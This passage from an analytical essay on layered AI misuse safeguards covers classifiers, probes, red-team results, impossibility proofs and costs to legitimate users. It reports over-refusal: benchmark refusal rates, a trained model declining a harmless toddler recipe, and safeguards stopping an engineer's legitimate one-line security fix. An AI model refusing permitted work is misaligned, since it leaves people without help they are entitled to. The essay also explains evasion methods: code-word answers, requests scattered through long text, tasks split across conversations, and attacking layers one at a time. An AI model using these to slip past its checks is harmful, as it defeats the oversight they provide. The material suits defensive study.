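| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Refusal training stopped about an eighth of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The input classifier stopped six sevenths of the remainder, and the output classifier stopped three quarters of what was left. But participants had written these prompts to get past a model that already had refusal training, so the sample contained few of the plain requests that such training handles well. The attack success rate without safeguards was also low, probably because participants had changed the meaning of many questions while disguising them. The comparison is good evidence that classifiers help against people trying to get around refusals, but we can learn little from it about how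 well refusal training works against everyone else.

Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers on the chemical-weapons rules and set them to block far fewer harmless requests. They tested the classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. The success rate fell from 86% with refusal training alone to less than 5%, and no single technique obtained answers to all ten questions. The attacks were static, and the researchers had chosen the classifiers' thresholds using the same jailbreaks, which gave the defence a small advantage.

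### Judging the answer together with the request

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two weaknesses in that design. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a harmful request through a long, harmless text, where the input classifier did not recognise it. Others got the model to answer in substitute terms. Suppose a customer and Quillby's assistant agree on code names for the ingredients. The customer can understand the resulting recipe, but an output classifier that has never seen the agreement does not recognise it as one.

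Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one *exchange classifier*. It checks the request first, then checks the answer alongside the request, in batches, as the model writes. The code names now help the customer much less because the classifier can also read the agreement. Scattered requests are also easier to detect because the model often reassembles the pieces at the start of its answer.

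Running a capable classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so the next version added a small classifier that screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm from the small classifier leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so the developer can set a low threshold for flagging. The small classifier sent about 10% of traffic to the larger one.

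This arrangement does not multiply protection in the way that three separate blocking layers do. To block an attack, both stages have to flag it, so their misses add up. If the first stage misses 2% of attacks and the second misses 10% of those it receives, the total is

2% + (98% × 10%) = 11.8%,

which is slightly worse than using the second stage alone. The benefit is lower cost.

### Reading the model's internal activity

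In the production version, the first stage is a *linear probe*, a very simple detector that works on numbers the main model has already computed. For each token, the probe multiplies every number in the model's internal activity by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w · h + b.

Here h is the list of numbers, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A high z means the exchange looks harmful. The researchers average z over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token does not set off an alarm.

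Each training label applied to a whole exchange, which caused a problem. Two conversations might begin with the same question about ovens, with only one going on to a secret recipe. Ordinary training would teach the probe to score questions about ovens as somewhat suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each token in the loss in proportion to e^z, where z is the averaged score. A token that scores 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. Scoring the harmless opening as harmless therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, even if the recipe follows, while a confident false alarm adds a lot.

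The probe improves robustness mainly by making different mistakes from a separate classifier. The researchers compared detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used for training. The probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, although the probe takes almost no compute to run. One possible reason is that the probe draws on a model that must understand a disguised request in order to answer it, while a separate classifier has to work out the meaning independently.

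In production, the final score for a suspicious exchange is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). But attackers can influence the internal activity that the probe measures. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that circumvented detectors of this kind.

### How often the newer systems failed

Red-teamers attacked each version with eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a technique as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

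| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries sent | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 |
| Production version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 |

Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the earlier system were universal, meaning that they worked on all eight questions. These four took an average of 27 hours to find. The exchange classifier had one universal jailbreak, which took 100 hours to find. Testers found no universal jailbreak in the production version, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, after more than 1,700 hours.

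The improvement is plausible, but the counts are very small. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities. If the newer system were no better, there would still be about a one in nine chance of finding one or none. For the exchange classifier, the chance of a result at least as good as the one observed would be about one in five. Anthropic also changed the tests during the series by replacing four of the eight questions, paying participants differently and giving them more guidance, and the versions guarded different models.

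Participants in the bounty found no universal jailbreak of the two-stage version, but experts working outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### The safety margin

Classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, and this safety margin also limits what a bypass can achieve. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

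Suppose Quillby's classifier scores requests from 0 to 100. Real attempts to get a secret recipe score 70 or more. Requests that score between 40 and 70 are nearly all harmless questions, such as why the ginger biscuit snaps. A customer then finds a rewording that lowers any score by 20 points.

If the bakery blocks requests that score 70 or more, the rewording is a serious problem, because a request for the recipe that would have scored 80 now scores 60 and gets through. If the bakery blocks requests that score 40 or more, that request is still blocked. The rewording then works only on requests that would have scored between 40 and 59, such as a question about why the biscuit snaps, so the customer still bypasses the classifier but the bakery loses very little.

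Anthropic calls this kind of bypass a minor jailbreak. A more serious jailbreak gets past the margin and reaches behaviour that is actually harmful. At the end of June 2026, the company considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 to be minor, including the one that had led to the model's withdrawal.

The margin helps most against techniques that make a request look only somewhat less suspicious. In the bakery example, a disguise that lowered scores by 50 points would get many recipe requests past it. Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic's judgement to some extent, because the company decides how wide the margin is and whether a given bypass stayed inside it.

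### Reviewing usage and checking accounts

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it aimed to make any remaining universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them on a large scale. It did not expect to prevent them all. An outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

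Reviewing usage is more likely to catch attackers who need many attempts, because each failed attempt can leave evidence. Suppose an attacker needs 200 attempts to find a working jailbreak, and each attempt has an independent 2% chance of leading staff to close the account. The chance of finishing on the same account is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. But an attacker who can freely open new accounts can keep going, so reviewing usage works better when accounts are hard to get.

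For models as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic requires all traffic, including traffic from business customers, to be available for safety review for 30 days. It says it will not train models on this data. One purpose is to find attacks spread across many requests, which a classifier checking one exchange at a time may miss. Because the review happens after the model has answered, it comes too late when a single answer is enough to cause harm.

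Account checks let a developer relax the other layers for some users. Anthropic did this for the cybersecurity organisations it trusted with Claude Mythos 5, and planned a similar programme for biology researchers. These users do not need to disguise legitimate work to get it past a classifier. The public version can also be stricter when some of the people most affected can get approved access instead. But the checks do not protect against an approved user who is malicious or loses control of an account.

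### Breaking layers one at a time

The three-layer calculation assumed that an attack either passed all the layers or failed. A user who can tell which layer blocked a request has a much easier task.

Added layers can be easier to get past when each one reveals its own decision, because a user can then work on them one at a time. A lock with three dials, each with 100 positions, shows the difference. If the lock gives no sign until all three dials are right, a thief may have to try 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, the thief needs at most 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 attempts.

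McKenzie and colleagues, from FAR.AI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested how much this matters. They built a layered system from open models, with one classifier on the request and another on the answer. Its best version completely stopped three existing attacks on a set of clearly harmful requests. The researchers then developed an attack that dealt with the layers in turn and combined the results. It succeeded on 71% of the requests when they could tell which layer had blocked each attempt. Without that information, an attack they had developed on a different system succeeded on 33%. They allowed up to 40 rewordings per request in both cases.

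The layers still gave some protection, since the staged attack was less successful than an ordinary attack on the same model without classifiers. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, a shorter account of the study, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) warn that commercial classifiers are probably larger and better trained than the ones they tested. But the test system could refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than most services could accept. The researchers also found weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking their components separately, so the approach is not limited to small open models.

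They mainly advise developers to hide which layer blocked a request. Refusals should look the same and take the same time whichever layer caused them, which may mean running every layer even after one has flagged the request. Developers should also keep their classifiers and any closely related models private, because an attacker can practise on a public copy without being noticed. Training classifiers on private data makes such practice less useful.

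Some of this advice conflicts with being open with ordinary users. Anthropic tells users whenever Fable 5's classifiers send a request to another model. The notice helps people with legitimate questions understand why a weaker model answered, but attackers also learn from it that a classifier flagged their request.

### What no filter can guarantee

Some researchers argue that filters have limits that better engineering cannot remove. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, give two main arguments.

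The first concerns filters that read only the answer. Suppose such a filter allows some answers and blocks others. A user and a model could agree on a code in which an allowed answer stands for a forbidden one. To stop forbidden content in every possible code, the filter would have to block the allowed answer too. The same applies to every other answer, so the filter must block everything or nothing.

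This proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes and that the code is hidden from the filter. Models in 2023 often made mistakes with complicated codes, though Glukhov and colleagues expected software tools to help. An exchange classifier weakens the second assumption because its input includes the user's instructions. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not cover filters that check the request and answer together.

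Their other argument does apply to such filters. A user can divide a harmful task into harmless parts, ask for each part in a separate conversation and combine the answers. At Quillby's, a customer might ask about the usual ratio of flour to butter one day, spices that go well with ginger another day, and baking times later. No single answer reveals a secret, and a filter that blocked all of them would make the assistant useless for baking.

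This works only if the user knows which parts to ask for and how they fit together. The method therefore helps people with some expertise more than the novices whom Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to stop. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring. A review of 30 days of conversations might connect the customer's questions, unless the customer spread them over several accounts or several companies' models.

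*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no filter with much less computing power than the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. Nearly all practical filters have this limitation, since a filter as large as the model it guards would be very expensive.

The proof relies on *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to make but slow to solve. A standard one asks for

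r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder when r, squared t times in succession, is divided by n. The number n is the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut and get the result in a few thousand steps. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do all t squarings one after another, and using more computers does not help. If t is a billion, the solver needs a billion steps.

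In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request so that only the solution to a puzzle unlocks it, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and carry out the request, but the filter does not, so it can't tell the prompt from an innocent one.

The theorem shows that such a model can exist, but not that any commercial model is like this. Ball and colleagues had to design one that searches its prompts for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. They describe its behaviour as contrived, but argue that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million in 2016 from a system built on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. That is a good reason not to treat a filter as a guarantee, but it is weaker evidence about today's jailbreaks, which work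 without cryptography and which classifiers often catch.

The theorem about prompts also leaves open the possibility of catching the harmful answer. Ball and colleagues have a separate result for filters that read answers, which covers even filters with more computing power than the model. But it concerns cases where the harm is very hard to recognise, as in a long business plan with a damaging consequence buried in it. They note that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. A secret recipe written out in plain words would be an easy case.

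Finally, both results apply only to filters without access to the model's weights or internal activity. A linear probe uses that internal activity and takes almost no compute to run, so the proofs do not rule out a detector of this kind, though they do not show that one would work.

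## What do layered safeguards cost legitimate users?

The safeguards around Quillby's secret recipes can also affect customers who have no interest in those recipes. Refusal training may have made the assistant worse at ordinary questions, and the assistant may refuse a harmless one. Checking every message takes computing power and time. If the bakery uses a fallback, a question that a classifier flags by mistake goes to a weaker assistant. A drop in the model's ability affects everyone who uses it, whereas refusals and fallbacks mostly affect people whose work resembles misuse, such as chemists and security engineers.

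### Lost ability

An *alignment tax* is the ability a model loses when its developer trains it to behave as intended. (The jailbreak tax, by contrast, affects the attacker.) In 2022, for example, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 after reinforcement learning on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by also training the model on ordinary text during reinforcement learning, which worked better than raising the penalty for drift.

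A year later, this kind of training had almost no effect on GPT-4's exam scores. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported an average score on multiple-choice exam questions of 73.7% before the training and 74.0% after. The training did damage the model's *calibration*, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. Before the training, answers the model gave an 80% probability were right about 80% of the time. Afterwards, its probabilities matched its accuracy much less closely.

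Larger losses reappeared with reasoning models. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, further trained a reasoning model with 32 billion weights on one of two sets of safety examples. Training on the first set, which contained long reasoning about each request, cut the share of harmful answers from about 60% to 31%, but average accuracy on three sets of mathematics and science questions fell from about 63% to 56%. Training on the second set, which contained flat refusals after a single short line of thought, almost eliminated harmful answers but cut accuracy to about 32%. Those examples had presumably taught the model to stop thinking early, which harms its mathematics much more than its refusals.

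Partly to avoid such losses, Han and colleagues (May 2026) designed a form of consistency training in which a model learns from its own answers. They compared it with the older version, in which the model learns to copy fixed answers, on hard science questions, mathematics and following instructions. The results depended heavily on what they were training the model to do.

| Aim of the training | Model | Copying fixed answers | Learning from its own answers |
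|---|---|---|---|
| Not adopting the user's mistakes | GPT-OSS-20B | lost 15 to 35 points | stayed within about 7 points |
| Mentioning hazards | Qwen3-4B | no measurable change | no measurable change |
| Resisting jailbreaks | GPT-OSS-20B | fell below 10% on all three tests | kept much of its accuracy |

The model scored below 10% on the science questions, where guessing would score about 25%, so lost knowledge alone can't explain the result. The model must often have failed to give a usable answer, and Han and colleagues found that it refused far too much.

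The newer method also has failures, including the large drops in Qwen3-8B's scores. Allowing for statistical error, it matched or beat the older method on every test, but a developer deciding whether to use it would care more about the comparison with the untrained model. Han and colleagues also did not test coding, long documents or the quality of conversation, where many customers would notice a loss first.

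Across these studies, models lose the most ability when the training examples teach them to answer in a style unlike their own, such as when a reasoning model is trained on flat refusals. The loss is smallest when training includes ordinary tasks or uses the model's own answers. Qwen3-8B doesn't fit this pattern, so developers still have to measure the loss for each model and each new round of training.

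### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* to measure over-refusal. It has 250 harmless questions, many of which contain an alarming word, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer program. Another 200 questions look similar but are harmful, so a model can't do well by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless questions outright and partly refused another 22%. Removing Meta's default safety instruction cut the outright refusals by more than half. The researchers blamed training that ties refusal to particular words.

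*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), the source of the 0.89 correlation between safety and over-refusal across 32 models, is a much larger test. It has 80,000 questions, which a language model produced by turning harmful requests into harmless ones that still looked suspicious. Other language models checked that the results were harmless, so some labels are probably wrong.

Refusal rates for harmless questions measured in 2026 range from under 1% to about 40% in *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* alone. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests*, Claude Opus 5 and its classifier together refused 23.6% of harmless questions that looked toxic. Researchers choose such questions because models tend to refuse them wrongly, so these rates are far higher than an ordinary user would see. If one harmless question in 1,000 were of this kind, the 23.6% rate would mean 236 such refusals per million harmless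 questions.

Training a model to be more careful can also produce refusals that its developers tried to prevent. When Han and colleagues trained models to mention hazards, they instructed the frozen copy that scored the answers to help, add the warning and not refuse. One trained model still declined to give a recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old, although it explained that the child could choke. On harmless questions about similar subjects, two of the three trained models did at least as well as before, but Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect.

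### Refusals per million requests

Classifiers add refusals to those the model already makes. The prototype that Anthropic opened to red-teamers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then listed many more permitted subjects, varied the training examples further and reset the thresholds. With rules against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. With rules against chemical weapons alone, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

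The last figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions, which are a small part of ordinary traffic but may be most of what a chemist asks.

Cunningham and colleagues reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for the 2026 production version. They measured it on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a *shadow deployment*, which records what a classifier would have blocked without blocking anything. The figure includes any harmful requests the system caught, so the rate of mistaken refusals may be lower.

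Cunningham and colleagues compare the two figures themselves, and the drop from 3,800 to 500 is nearly 90%. But the two systems covered different subjects and were more than a year of model development apart, and the researchers measured the older one on conversations and the newer one on single queries. A fairer comparison is with the separate input and output classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues built and ran for the same paper.

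| System | Refusals per million queries | Added computing (separate classifiers = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 730 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 380 | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 360 | 27.8 |
| Production version with probe | 500 | 3.5 |

By these figures, the production version refuses about a third fewer queries than the older design, but somewhat more than the two versions in between. Its main advantage is that it needs less computing power.

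### Computing and delay

Sharma and colleagues reported that their 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model they guarded.

The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the cost the separate classifiers added, not of the model's own cost. If those classifiers also added 23.7% to the model's cost, the production version would add 3.5% of that, or about 0.8%, and a $100 bill would become $100.83. This conversion is rough because the 2026 comparison used different classifiers to guard a different model.

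The linear probe accounts for most of the reduction in computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading every layer of a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights, small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. The probe also passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, compared with about 10% for the small classifier it replaced.

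The delay a classifier adds depends on when it runs as well as how much computation it does. If Quillby's assistant takes 30 seconds to write an answer and a filter checks only finished answers, the customer waits at least 30 seconds to see any text. Anthropic's output classifier avoids this by scoring the text as it appears, but it may cut off an answer that the customer has already started reading.

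### Monitoring and privacy

Reviewing conversations after the model responds doesn't delay users, and it can take very little extra compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude judge each conversation just after it responds. Because the model has already processed the conversation, the judgement takes only a short instruction and a few tokens of output. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

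A 1% rate means 10,000 flags per million harmless conversations, which would be intolerable if each one blocked an answer. Here, a flag carries a priority score that helps determine whether a person should review the conversation. A legitimate user therefore loses some privacy.

Anthropic created a problem for some businesses when it began requiring 30 days of stored traffic for its most capable models, because their contracts had said the company would keep none. *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, announced an alternative that Anthropic had developed with more than 100 customers. Automated monitoring runs on data in cloud storage that the customer controls, and the customer's own staff do any human review by default. Eligible businesses can keep their old terms until the alternative is ready.

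### When a weaker model answers

Claude Fable 5 was the first Anthropic model to routinely pass flagged requests to a weaker model. When it launched on 9 June 2026, classifiers sent Claude Opus 4.8 flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and suspected attempts to copy Fable's abilities into a competing model. Anthropic's early data showed that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but nearly all requests about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model.

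The June patch caused more false alarms for programmers, but Anthropic did not say how many more. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that scores on one benchmark fell about 10 points compared with June, with the worst results on tasks that involve tracking how software behaves. Fallbacks are a plausible cause, but the report does not separate their effect from that of other changes.

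In August Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier by rewriting its list of permitted and forbidden content, with advice from internal and outside experts, and retraining it. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and biology coursework, and clinicians could get more help from it. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The change may therefore have helped students much more than virologists.

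In September, with Fable 5.1, the company revised its cybersecurity safeguards. It told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under the previous safeguards. Some of that reduction came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do, so the classifier no longer has to block those requests. Requests to write exploits, carry out authorised attacks on a system or scan compiled programs for flaws still go to an Opus model.

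Anthropic's safety documentation for Fable 5.1 describes a wider safety margin than before, because the model is better at hacking, and fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. These can both be true if the classifier has become more accurate, but the definition of a false positive also matters. The documentation defines it as a use the classifier is not intended to block, which seems to exclude harmless requests inside the margin, since Anthropic means to block those. Anthropic's August announcement counted such requests as false positives. A user whose harmless question goes to another model has the same experience under either definition. Fable 5.1's safeguards also remained more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

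Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes strong safeguards for the public model, along with wider access programmes for organisations that need fewer safeguards. The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, says that "many queries" in biology and cybersecurity go to less capable models, but gives no rate. Most applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, although Opus 5.5 is now available. Companies that build on the model directly have to set up the fallback themselves.

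### How much weaker the answers are

Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, so the gap between their scores is a rough measure of how much Fable's stricter safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, and Opus 5 scored 52.3%. The stricter safeguards therefore removed about three fifths of Mythos 5.1's lead over Opus 5 on this test.

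The gap was much smaller on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, where Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. The 0.7-point difference is well within the margin of error Anthropic gave for the test in September. The smaller gap also isn't evidence that the safeguards improved between versions 5.1 and 5.2, because the two tests contain different kinds of work.

Opus 5, which answers flagged biology questions, scored only 29.0% on the same science test. If few tasks trigger a fallback, the average hardly changes, even though users whose tasks do trigger one get a far less capable model. The 0.7-point difference could therefore understate how much performance a biologist loses.

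### Why sessions and traffic are not comparable

The launch figure for Fable 5 was under 5% of *sessions*, and the figure for the 2026 classifiers was 0.05% of *queries*. The two aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain one request or hundreds and counts as affected if any of them triggers a fallback.

Suppose each request has an independent 0.1% chance of triggering one. A chat of 10 requests is then affected about 1% of the time. For an automated job that makes 500 requests, the chance is

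1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

Heloir Yan makes a similar point in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* about a programming job that runs unattended for eight hours. Such a job has many more chances to be interrupted than a few questions in a chat window, so the 5% figure is less reassuring for the person running it. A fallback halfway through may also affect all the later steps, because they build on the weaker model's work.

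Requests are not fully independent, since a session about network security can trigger a classifier repeatedly while a session about poetry never does. An average therefore hides large differences between users. Suppose 3% of sessions belong to biologists and security engineers, and the safeguards affect all of those sessions and 2% of the rest. The overall rate is still under 5% (3% + 97% × 2% ≈ 4.9%).

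The two systems also differed in the topics they covered and how they handled flagged queries. Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Fable 5's also covered cybersecurity and most of ordinary biology. The earlier system refused flagged queries, while Fable 5's sent them to Opus 4.8 to answer.

### Limits that users could not see

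Users who know about a fallback can at least reword the question or check the answer more carefully, but some of Fable 5's fallbacks were hidden at launch. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that AI researchers and developers had accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". Within days, the company agreed to make those fallbacks visible.

Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so the company has to make it robust, which takes time. It can aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly, with very few false positives, and release it sooner. Anthropic concluded that choosing an invisible safeguard "was the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

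The episode illustrates why counting false positives misses some of the harm to legitimate users. A researcher who gets a poor result from a secretly limited model might abandon a sound idea or publish an incorrect comparison between models. Even users who were never limited had reason to wonder whether a disappointing answer was the model's best.

### Anthropic's reason for accepting the cost

Anthropic argues that the realistic alternative to blocking almost all biology questions was to delay Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including programmers and lawyers, while it refined the classifier. Biologists whose questions went to Opus 4.8 got answers from the model that had been Anthropic's best publicly available one the day before.

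The company also argues that in biology the content of a request often doesn't show whether it is dangerous. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research in which scientists isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone planning a weapon could describe the work in the same terms.

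A simple calculation shows why such a developer might block so much. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, H the damage from answering a harmful one, and c the cost of blocking a harmless one. If blocking prevents the damage, it is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c / (c + H).

Suppose a leaked recipe does Quillby's 100 times as much harm as turning away an innocent customer. The bakery should then block any request with more than a 1 in 101 chance of being an attempt to get a recipe. If blocked customers instead get an answer from a weaker assistant that never learned the recipes, wrongly blocking one might do only a quarter as much harm. The bakery should then lower its threshold to 1 in 401. A fallback can therefore justify wrongly blocking many more customers, because each mistake does less harm.

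If H is a catastrophe, the threshold is close to zero and the formula favours blocking nearly everything in the field, as Anthropic did at first. But nobody can measure H or p with any confidence, and a large enough guess for H can justify almost any restriction. H should also include only the damage the model adds beyond what other tools make possible. Anthropic found in its assessments that Fable 5 could give a malicious biologist abilities unavailable anywhere else, which supports a strict policy for advanced work. That finding is a much weaker reason to block questions about laboratory results, and the company stopped blocking most of those within two months.

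The argument from delay also weakens over time. It is a good reason to launch with crude safeguards and refine them later, but five months after the first launch, Fable 5.2 still sent many biology questions elsewhere. The remaining restrictions have to be justified by the danger of the work itself.

### Proving a legitimate purpose

Anthropic runs two programmes for people whose legitimate work the safeguards block. Security teams can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, and researchers to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which the company developed with the US government. Members get versions of Anthropic's models with looser safeguards in their own field, and the other safeguards stay in place.

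In September 2026, only certain organisations in the United States could use Mythos 5.1, and the life sciences programme had just enrolled its first participants. By November, security teams could apply for Mythos 5.2 and for versions of Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 with reduced restrictions.

Applying for verification is also a burden, and it is heaviest for people without a large employer's support. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product the engineer works on. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped it from finishing. The engineer could have applied, but objected to waiting several business days, handing over an identity document and giving up any exemption from data storage, all without a guarantee of approval.

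Such complaints also matter commercially. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), a more intelligent model is no longer enough for a successful release, because customers also expect the developer to deal with their concerns.

The engineer also objects that criminals don't apply for permission, since they can use open models without safeguards. Anthropic can answer that its strictest limits restrict abilities those models lack. But the engineer then turned to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which confirmed the flaw and helped to fix it. Blocking Claude from a task like that does little to stop an attacker, who can use the same open model. Anthropic could still defend the block as part of the safety margin around more dangerous work. One angry post can't show how often this happens, but in this case Anthropic lost a customer's work to another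 model and probably prevented no harm.
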